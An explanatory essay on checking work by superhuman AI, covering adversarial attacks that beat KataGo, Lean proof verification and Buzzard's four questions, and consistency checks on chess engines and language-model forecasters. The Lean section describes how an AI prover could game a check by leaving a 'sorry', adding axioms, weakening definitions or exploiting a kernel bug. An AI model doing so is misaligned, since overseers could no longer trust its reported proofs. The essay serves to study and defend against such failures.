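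Professionals tested some of AlphaGo's other ideas. DeepMind (2017) describes an early corner invasion that excited them, and at least one had already tried it in an official game.

The commentators also misjudged moves because they applied a different criterion from AlphaGo's. Late in the second game, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blatant mistake because it gave away points. But AlphaGo had been built to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. This criterion fits the rules of Go, under which a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

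### A weakness in KataGo that ordinary opponents had missed

By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and many professionals and amateurs had used it for practice and analysis since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to beat it without playing better Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal weights. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They started training against early, weaker versions of KataGo because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full-strength version and learn little.

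The first adversary won by a technicality. It took one corner and left stones scattered across the rest of the board. KataGo passed too early, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. Human players would normally remove the scattered stones as dead and award KataGo a large win. The computer rules in KataGo's settings leave them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). These were real wins under the written specification, though few Go players would accept them as good Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

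The researchers repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and this time they found a weakness in its play. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. In a typical game described in *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% by move 9, and KataGo then fell into a trap that a human would easily see. The estimate usually stayed above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before the capture.

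The adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, meaning that KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move. At that setting, KataGo plays much better than any human. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. By Elo's formula, a score of 97.3% implies a lead of about 620 points over KataGo, which no other results support. A single rating can't describe these results because it assumes that players can be ranked in order of strength.

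A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo's record was accurate, but almost all its opponents had been trying to play good Go, so the record contained very little evidence about how it would do against opponents who played strangely on purpose.

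Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to include ring positions in its training. The second was to have an attacker and a defender take turns to improve over nine rounds. The third was to build a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each.

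| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the attacker won only 27% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. But new attackers kept finding variations on the ring, which look similar to a human player, and one found a different trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. A developer who tested only against the original adversary would have concluded that the problem was solved.

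*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, exploitability. It is the average, across players, of the most an opponent could gain by switching to the best possible strategy against that player's fixed one. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a value of zero means that no opponent could exploit either strategy. Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best reply to everything a player might do, which is feasible only in small games. In Go, an attacker can prove that a strategy has a weakness by exploiting it, but an attacker that fails may just not be good enough.

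### What makes a game checkable

Games suit this kind of check because the players agree on the winning condition before they start. KataGo's early passes were a rare case in which the written rules and ordinary practice gave different winners, and the researchers could settle it by changing the program's settings and playing again. When people agree on what counts as success only after seeing the result, they can choose a standard that the result meets.

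Games are also easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues could play 1,000 games from the same starting position, and losing a game of Go harms nobody. A hospital that adopts a new staffing policy gets one result a year, and it cannot rerun that year under the old policy to check whether a mild winter explains the result.

The result does not depend on the player's own opinion. KataGo's estimate of 99% did not affect the score once its stones were captured. Resignation is a partial exception because it relies on the loser's judgement that the position is hopeless. All five games between AlphaGo and Lee ended this way. But a player who resigns is judging against his own interest, and he can play on if in doubt until the board is full enough to count.

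## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Playing 1,000 games gives good evidence of a program's strength, but no number of examples can establish a claim about every whole number. Mathematicians prove such claims, and someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition, about a hundred years old, of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Checking the list one statement at a time takes patience but no insight.

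Almost nobody writes proofs this way, because the proofs would be far too long. Mathematicians leave out steps they expect a trained reader to supply, and sometimes a missing step turns out to be false. Proof assistants are programs that make something like Hilbert's standard practical. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a form these programs could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this work took about 20 person-years for the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres. AI systems now do much of this translation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

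### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language for precise definitions, statements and proofs. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces it with a theorem stating that 2 = 2. The statement comes first, then the sign ":=", then the proof. Anyone who hasn't written the proof yet can put "sorry" in its place.

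Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. She writes m = 2i and n = 2j, and claims that m + n = 2(i + j). Lean expands this into a complete proof, including the steps that replace m and n and apply the rule that 2i + 2j = 2(i + j). A small program called the kernel then checks every inference.

Only the kernel, the small program that checks the proof, has to be right about the logic. The proof may come from a mathematician, a search program or an AI that guesses, and a bad guess fails the check. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". In complexity theory terms, the proof is a certificate, and a person can rely on the verdict without reading the proof.

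She does need to know what the theorem states, including what each term means. Many of the terms are defined in Mathlib, a shared library of more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

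Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily a statement can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Buzzard writes a Lean statement which looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give 0 + 0 = 0, and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement, because a false statement can be grammatical. The kernel will reject any attempted proof of it but would accept a proof of its negation, which would take about a line.

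Mathematicians already know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so that line would lead them to look for a mistake in the Lean version. If the same slip occurred in an open conjecture, they would have no known answer to compare the result with, and they might mistake a disproof of the faulty version for a discovery until somebody read the statement.

Other slips make a statement true for the wrong reason. Suppose someone repairs Buzzard's version by requiring a, b and c to be positive, and adds the condition that a is less than c, which any solution would have to meet. If she types the condition backwards, as c < a, the statement becomes true and easy to prove, because aⁿ alone is bigger than cⁿ. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the statement no longer covers any of the cases that made the theorem hard.

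### Buzzard's four questions about AI-written code

Buzzard's post responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. He says around 45% came with some Lean code, though he also counts 290 theorems with code, which is nearer 40%. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. He sets out four questions to ask before accepting that Lean has verified a paper's theorem, and says nobody has yet answered them all for many of these papers. He has no reason to expect any would fail.

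Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. For around 38 of the 290 theorems it does not, because the code never states the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that impressive in itself, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily believe the code proved the whole conjecture.

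A Lean expert can usually compare two statements quickly, but not if the definitions are long. A proposed Lean formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts.

The next step is to check that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process it from beginning to end. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

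Code submitted as a proof may not prove the theorem as stated. An AI could leave a "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) in the code, add the desired result as a new axiom, or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial while its wording stays the same. For this reason, the Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use Comparator to test AI systems on open problems. They keep a trusted copy of each statement, and Comparator rejects any submission whose statement or underlying definitions differ from that copy. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

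Buzzard's last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. This happened on July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no "sorry" but relied on a kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the team had a fix ready within an hour of his report. Lean now ships with several independently written kernels, and a false proof would have to pass all of them.

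Even a perfect kernel would be useless if the logic it implements were contradictory. Hales responds to this concern by citing a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate between a system very close to Lean's and ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in one would produce a contradiction in the other, and few mathematicians expect to find one in either.

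A computer can do nearly all the work on the last three questions, but the first requires someone who knows what the author meant. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, reports applying the four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and the site repaired them without changing any statement. But 13 sentences on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

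### When a proof is evidence about its statement

Buzzard gives another example in which the proof serves as a check on the statement, reversing the usual order. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the theorem. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked carefully that the sporadic groups in the Lean statement are the right ones. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

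Normally a reader first checks that the code states the theorem correctly, then accepts the proof as showing that the theorem is true. In this case mathematicians already believed the theorem, and Buzzard takes the proof as evidence that the code states it correctly.

His inference is reasonable because many possible mistakes would have made the statement false. Suppose a mistake in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, made the code describe some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the statement could not be proved.

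The proof gives no protection against mistakes that leave the statement true. If the list contained an extra group, every finite simple group would still be on it. If the definition of "simple" were too strict, the theorem would cover fewer groups and be easier to prove. One such mistake comes from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems written in Lean. A contributor defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has coefficient 0 for every power above its highest, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would have been true but without content.

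How much a proof should reassure anyone therefore depends on how likely each kind of mistake is, and on how hard the intended theorem is to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Lean statement has an 80% chance of being right, a 15% chance of containing a mistake that makes it false, and a 5% chance of containing one that makes it true but too weak. If the theorem is already known and the prover is certain to succeed with any true version, a proof eliminates the 15%. The chance of a mistake falls from 20% to

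5 / (80 + 5) = 5.9%.

Now suppose the problem is open. The AI has a 5% chance of proving the intended statement and a 50% chance of proving the weak one. After a proof, the chance that the statement is too weak is

(5 × 0.5) / (80 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.5) = 2.5 / 6.5, or about 38%.

That is higher than the 20% chance of any mistake before the proof arrived. The proof's arrival makes the statement more credible in one case and less credible in the other. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on open conjectures about number sequences, likewise expects misstated conjectures to be easier to resolve than correct ones. The effect weakens as AI systems improve. If the AI had a 50% chance of proving the intended statement too, the figure would return to 5.9%.

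In this calculation, the classification is closer to the known theorem, which supports Buzzard's judgement. But the calculation assumes that nobody changes the statement after the proof attempt begins. A prover that can edit the definitions when it gets stuck is more likely to succeed on a weak statement, so its proof is weaker evidence. Proving extra theorems about the definitions helps. For instance, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so proving that the group in the code has exactly that many would rule out many possible slips. Formal Conjectures includes 2,144 test statements of this general kind. All such tests require someone to know facts about the right object in advance.

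### Erdős problem 124

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version of problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle produced a correct proof within hours.

The problem concerns sums of distinct powers. One example uses the bases 3, 4 and 7, with 1 counted as a power of each. The powers, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Each is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it. The numbers before 9, for instance, add up to 17. Brown's criterion then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list, with each entry used at most once.

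Erdős asked whether all sufficiently large numbers are sums of this kind whenever the bases are 3 or more and the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, they add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The answer is yes, and the argument is short. The powers of d smaller than a number x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, which satisfies Brown's criterion.

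The harder version, which Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996, does not allow 1 in the sums. With 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins at 3, so Brown's criterion fails at once. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked in two obscure 1997 collections. But the AI's solution seemed to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. He also gave a reason to doubt this, since the 1996 paper never mentions the easy solution, as if its authors had overlooked it. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said more firmly that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis".

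*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the DeepMind collection, reports that the Lean statement also included an extra assumption by accident. This did no damage because Aristotle's proof never used the assumption. The more serious fault was an omission in the printed problem. Even a careful comparison of the Lean code with Erdős's words could not have revealed it. Bloom recognised it because he knew the earlier paper.

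Problem 728 was even easier to satisfy as written. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b much larger than n, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Setting b = n works, because both products are then n! × a!, and a can be as large as one likes. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, writes up an AI's Lean proof of a version that excludes this choice by keeping a and b below a fixed fraction of n. Mathematicians counted the proof as a solution, and the problem as the first Erdős problem an AI had fully resolved by itself.

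Sometimes a single word has several reasonable meanings. One part of problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the claim for lower density remained open. Whether the problem counts as solved depends on which kind of density Erdős meant.

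### How often formal statements are wrong

The best available figures come from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, where by late 2026 contributors had corrected 291 statements that did not express their source's intended meaning.

| Source of the error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's grammar | 9 | Misplaced brackets |
| How Lean represents objects | 103 | Natural numbers include 0, and 2 − 5 equals 0 |
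| Translation of the source | 140 | A condition in the source is missing |
| Unstated conventions | 23 | The source meant only large numbers |
| Misquotation in the literature | 15 | "Exactly" replaces "at most" |
| The original problem | 1 | Problem 728 lacks an upper limit |

In the first three rows, which account for 87% of the corrections, the source was accurate and explicit, so a careful reader who knew Lean could have caught the error by comparing the two texts. The other 39 corrections required someone who knew the mathematics well enough to see what the source's author had meant.

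These figures count only errors that people found. In a separate audit of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and test statements, reviewers found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak, which is the dangerous kind of mistake. *OEIS Open* reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that one AI system had resolved and found none misstated.

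DeepMind also looks for errors by regularly having its own theorem prover try to prove or disprove statements in the collection. The people who inspect its successes mostly find misstatements, as one would expect from the calculation for open problems. *h1* (2026) reports that another AI proved two open conjectures about graphs after their Lean statements were corrected.

It is safest for someone other than the prover to write the statement before a proof exists. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used a statement already in Formal Conjectures, with little more than the notation changed. The statement also shows the scope of the result, which concerns fluids under an outside force and establishes two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

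### The written proof and the reader

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT drafted an argument and Aristotle turned it into Lean. After the Lean proof was finished, the mathematicians noticed that a step in ChatGPT's draft did not work, which puzzled them because the kernel had accepted the Lean proof. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked, so the Lean code proved the theorem even though ChatGPT's draft did not.

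In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof likewise fails to correspond to its written one. This criticizes the written proof as an explanation but does not refute the formal theorem. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it. A reader may still be able to resolve the ambiguities in a particular text, for instance by asking its author what he meant, just as it is sometimes possible to determine whether a particular program halts.

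In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Friedman (2026) says that he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. His example is that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third soon sees why there can't be one, but a report that a program has checked the claim would not show her why.

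The description is fair, though mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they never read. A kernel is more dependable than a tired referee, but its authority is much narrower. Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but only for checking inferences. A human sceptic at a seminar can also ask what the speaker means by "density", or why the sums are allowed to use 1. For the classification of finite simple groups, someone would have to question 5,600 lines of definitions in this way, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who says they have done so.

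## Testing for consistency when no answer is known

Lean can check a proof only if someone supplies an exact statement and an argument for it, but most programs produce numbers with no proof attached. An engineer runs a program to predict how a new bridge will sway in the wind because she doesn't know the answer, so she has no correct answer to compare the output with.

Software testers call any means of checking whether an output is right a "test oracle". In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) discussed programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle takes too much effort to use. The bridge program has no oracle until someone builds the bridge. A payroll program that prints a million pages has one in principle, since clerks could redo every sum by hand, but their work would cost too much.

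Testers who don't know the correct answer have to use weaker evidence, which can mislead them into passing a program that did something wrong or failing one that behaved properly. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first error a miss and the second a false alarm.

### Relations between correct answers

A tester who doesn't know any of the correct outputs may still know how two of them are related. For the sine function,

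sin(x) = sin(π − x)

for every x. Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for sin(1), and the tester has no idea whether that is right. She runs the program again on π − 1, about 2.1416, and expects the same number. If she gets 0.8390, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though she can't tell which. T. Y. Chen and two colleagues introduced this method in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing.

The test catches some common mistakes. A program that wrongly treats its input as degrees returns 0.0175 for 1 and 0.0374 for 2.1416. But a program that returns 0 for every input passes, and so does one that returns twice the sine. The tester can rule out both with a second identity, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, because the left side equals 0 for the first program and 4 for the second.

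A program that returns −sin(x) satisfies both identities for every x. To catch the error, the tester needs a fact that fixes the sign, such as sin(π/2) = 1. She then relies on one known answer, though not the answer to the question she is asking.

### Programs that check other programs

A program that passes a metamorphic test may still be wrong, and the test gives no estimate of how likely that is. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced a stricter kind of check. Let f be the function someone wants to compute, P a program that is supposed to compute it, and x the input she cares about. A checker for f is a second program that can make random choices and run P on other inputs. It must finish in polynomial time and meet two conditions, which Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, state as follows:

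1. if P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 2/3;
2. if P's output on x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The figure of 2/3 is not a serious weakness, because the user can repeat the check and take the majority verdict. After 101 runs, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the definition allows the checker to accept or reject the output for x. The checker can therefore raise a false alarm about a correct output, but only when the program has a fault somewhere.

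Blum and Kannan also wanted a checker to be simpler than the known programs for f and different from them. Otherwise a user could check an output by recomputing it with a similar program, which might contain the same bug. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues think this still allows checkers to be too complicated, since a complicated checker can have bugs of its own. They prefer programs that supply a certificate with every output, so that a very simple checker is enough. Blum and Kannan mostly took programs as they were, without certificates. Under their approach, some functions have no checker if certain widely held assumptions in complexity theory are true.

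Blum later worked with Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld on using consistency to correct errors as well as find them. For example, a program might be meant to multiply a whole number from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits. The correct function satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), if every sum also keeps only its last three digits. The program might be wrong on 1% of inputs, without anyone knowing which.

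To find f(123), the user picks a random number r from 0 to 999, runs the program on 123 + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any of the thousand numbers, so the chance that either output is wrong is at most 2%. This holds even if 123 is one of the inputs the program gets wrong.

The method works only if the program is already right most of the time. A program that multiplied everything by 8 would satisfy the addition rule, and the correction would return the same wrong answers. Checking one known value, f(1) = 7, would reveal the error. That value and the addition rule determine the whole function, since f(2) must be 7 + 7, f(3) must be 7 + 7 + 7, and so on.

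### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check for matrix multiplication that needs no known answers and has a guaranteed error rate. Matrices are rectangular grids of numbers. The entry in row i and column j of the product AB is found by multiplying the numbers in row i of A by the matching numbers in column j of B and adding the results. Computing the whole product this way takes n³ multiplications when both matrices have n rows and n columns.

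Suppose that

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

where each inner bracket is a row, and that a program claims their product is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Freivalds' test can find the mistake without computing that entry. The checker chooses a random list of 0s and 1s, called a vector, and multiplies both sides by it. If C = AB, then Cr must equal A(Br) for every vector r. With r = (1, 1),

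Br = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15),

A(Br) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93),

Cr = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).

The results differ, so C is wrong. The checker also learns that the error is in the second row, but not that the entry should be 50.

With r = (1, 0), she would have missed the error, because the 0 removes the second column of C from the calculation. Br is then (5, 7), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (19, 43). Only two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error, so a random choice has a 1/2 chance of exposing it.

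The chance of catching the error is at least 1/2 for any wrong product, whatever its size. Let D be the difference C − AB. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Once every entry of r except the jth has been chosen, row i of Dr equals some number s if the jth entry is 0, and s + d if it is 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the random choice of the jth entry exposes the error at least half the time.

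A single failed trial proves that the product is wrong, because a correct product always passes. A wrong product passes k independent trials with probability at most (1/2)ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. Each trial multiplies a grid by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications for grids with n rows and columns. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes a billion.

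UC Davis' *Lecture 10* describes Strassen's method, a faster way to multiply matrices that takes about n to the power 2.81 steps. The lecture notes that efficient code tends to be complicated and may therefore contain bugs, which is why a short check is useful. It draws the entries of r from all the real numbers between 0 and 1 instead of just 0 and 1. With exact arithmetic, the 51 would then go undetected only if the second entry of r were exactly 0.

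The checker has to choose the vector after she receives the product. If the program had access to her choice of (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. A specification is different because she should fix it in advance.

Freivalds' test works so well because the checker knows the whole criterion, C = AB, and can test all of it at once with a random vector. The sine identities express only part of the criterion for a correct sine program, so some wrong programs satisfy them no matter how many times the tester repeats the test.

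### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

For most questions people want to ask a very capable AI, only partial relations are available. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for relations that a person could confirm without knowing any of the answers. They define a check by two conditions, P and Q, such that if a set of questions satisfies P, the correct answers must satisfy Q. If the model's answers to those questions break Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage.

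Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A spectator can't say what the right score is, but the rules of chess imply that some scores should match. If no pawns are on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the score. Swapping the two sides' positions and whose turn it is shouldn't change it either. When a player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after it. The score should also stay about the same after Leela's own recommended move, apart from a small drift as the game gets closer to its end.

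| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to force mate. Someone who knew only the rules of chess could see from those two numbers that something was wrong.

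Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for bad positions, using a program that kept the positions with the largest discrepancies and varied them. This found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did. The percentages in the table therefore show how often Leela fails on ordinary positions, and an opponent who searched for failures could find more.

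The researchers then tested two language models on 380 questions about the future, with several variants of each. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| What should hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
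| Forecasts that can only rise or fall with time do so, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row is Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues take it as a sign that more complex checks may go on exposing errors as models improve. They may be right, but some of the contrast between the rows arises because they measured this row more strictly than the others. In the first row, a strong violation is a gap of more than 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule they took the square root of the gap, so a gap of just over 4 points counted as strong.

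Random variation explains only a little of the inconsistency. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as with reworded questions.

In law, experts often disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then changed each suspect's record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model first refused bail and then granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. We can tell that this is a mistake without knowing which suspects deserve bail.

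A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

These checks can also raise false alarms. If two wordings of a legal fact differ slightly in meaning, a careful judge could reasonably treat them differently. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo write the new wordings and checked them by hand, but they admit they may have missed some differences.

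A low failure rate on the bail checks is also weak evidence that a model makes good decisions. A model that refused bail to everyone would be perfectly consistent, but many of its decisions would be wrong. Fluri and colleagues point out more generally that a model can pass every check and still have undiscovered errors.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Forecasting is a good way to test whether consistent models tend to be right, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten consistency checks on a range of language models. They used questions whose outcomes they already knew but which were decided after the models' training data ended.

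They measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, promising to pay $1 if that candidate wins. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so she keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers used a more elaborate betting market based on the same principle. Because even a good forecaster's numbers vary a little between runs, they ignored small discrepancies and counted a failure only when the inconsistency was at least about as large as giving two opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to 110%.

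By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, gave inconsistent forecasts for an event and its opposite more than half the time.

Paleka and colleagues could measure accuracy separately with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and they excluded any forecaster that did worse.

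Some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. One check requires that the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q if P happens, equal the chance of both. The correlation between violations of this rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions taken from the news. For the simpler rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke the rule more tended to forecast slightly better. Few models were tested, and part of any correlation arises because better models are usually both more accurate and more consistent.

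Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers until no bettor could profit from the differences. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules the program used, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the opposite-events rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

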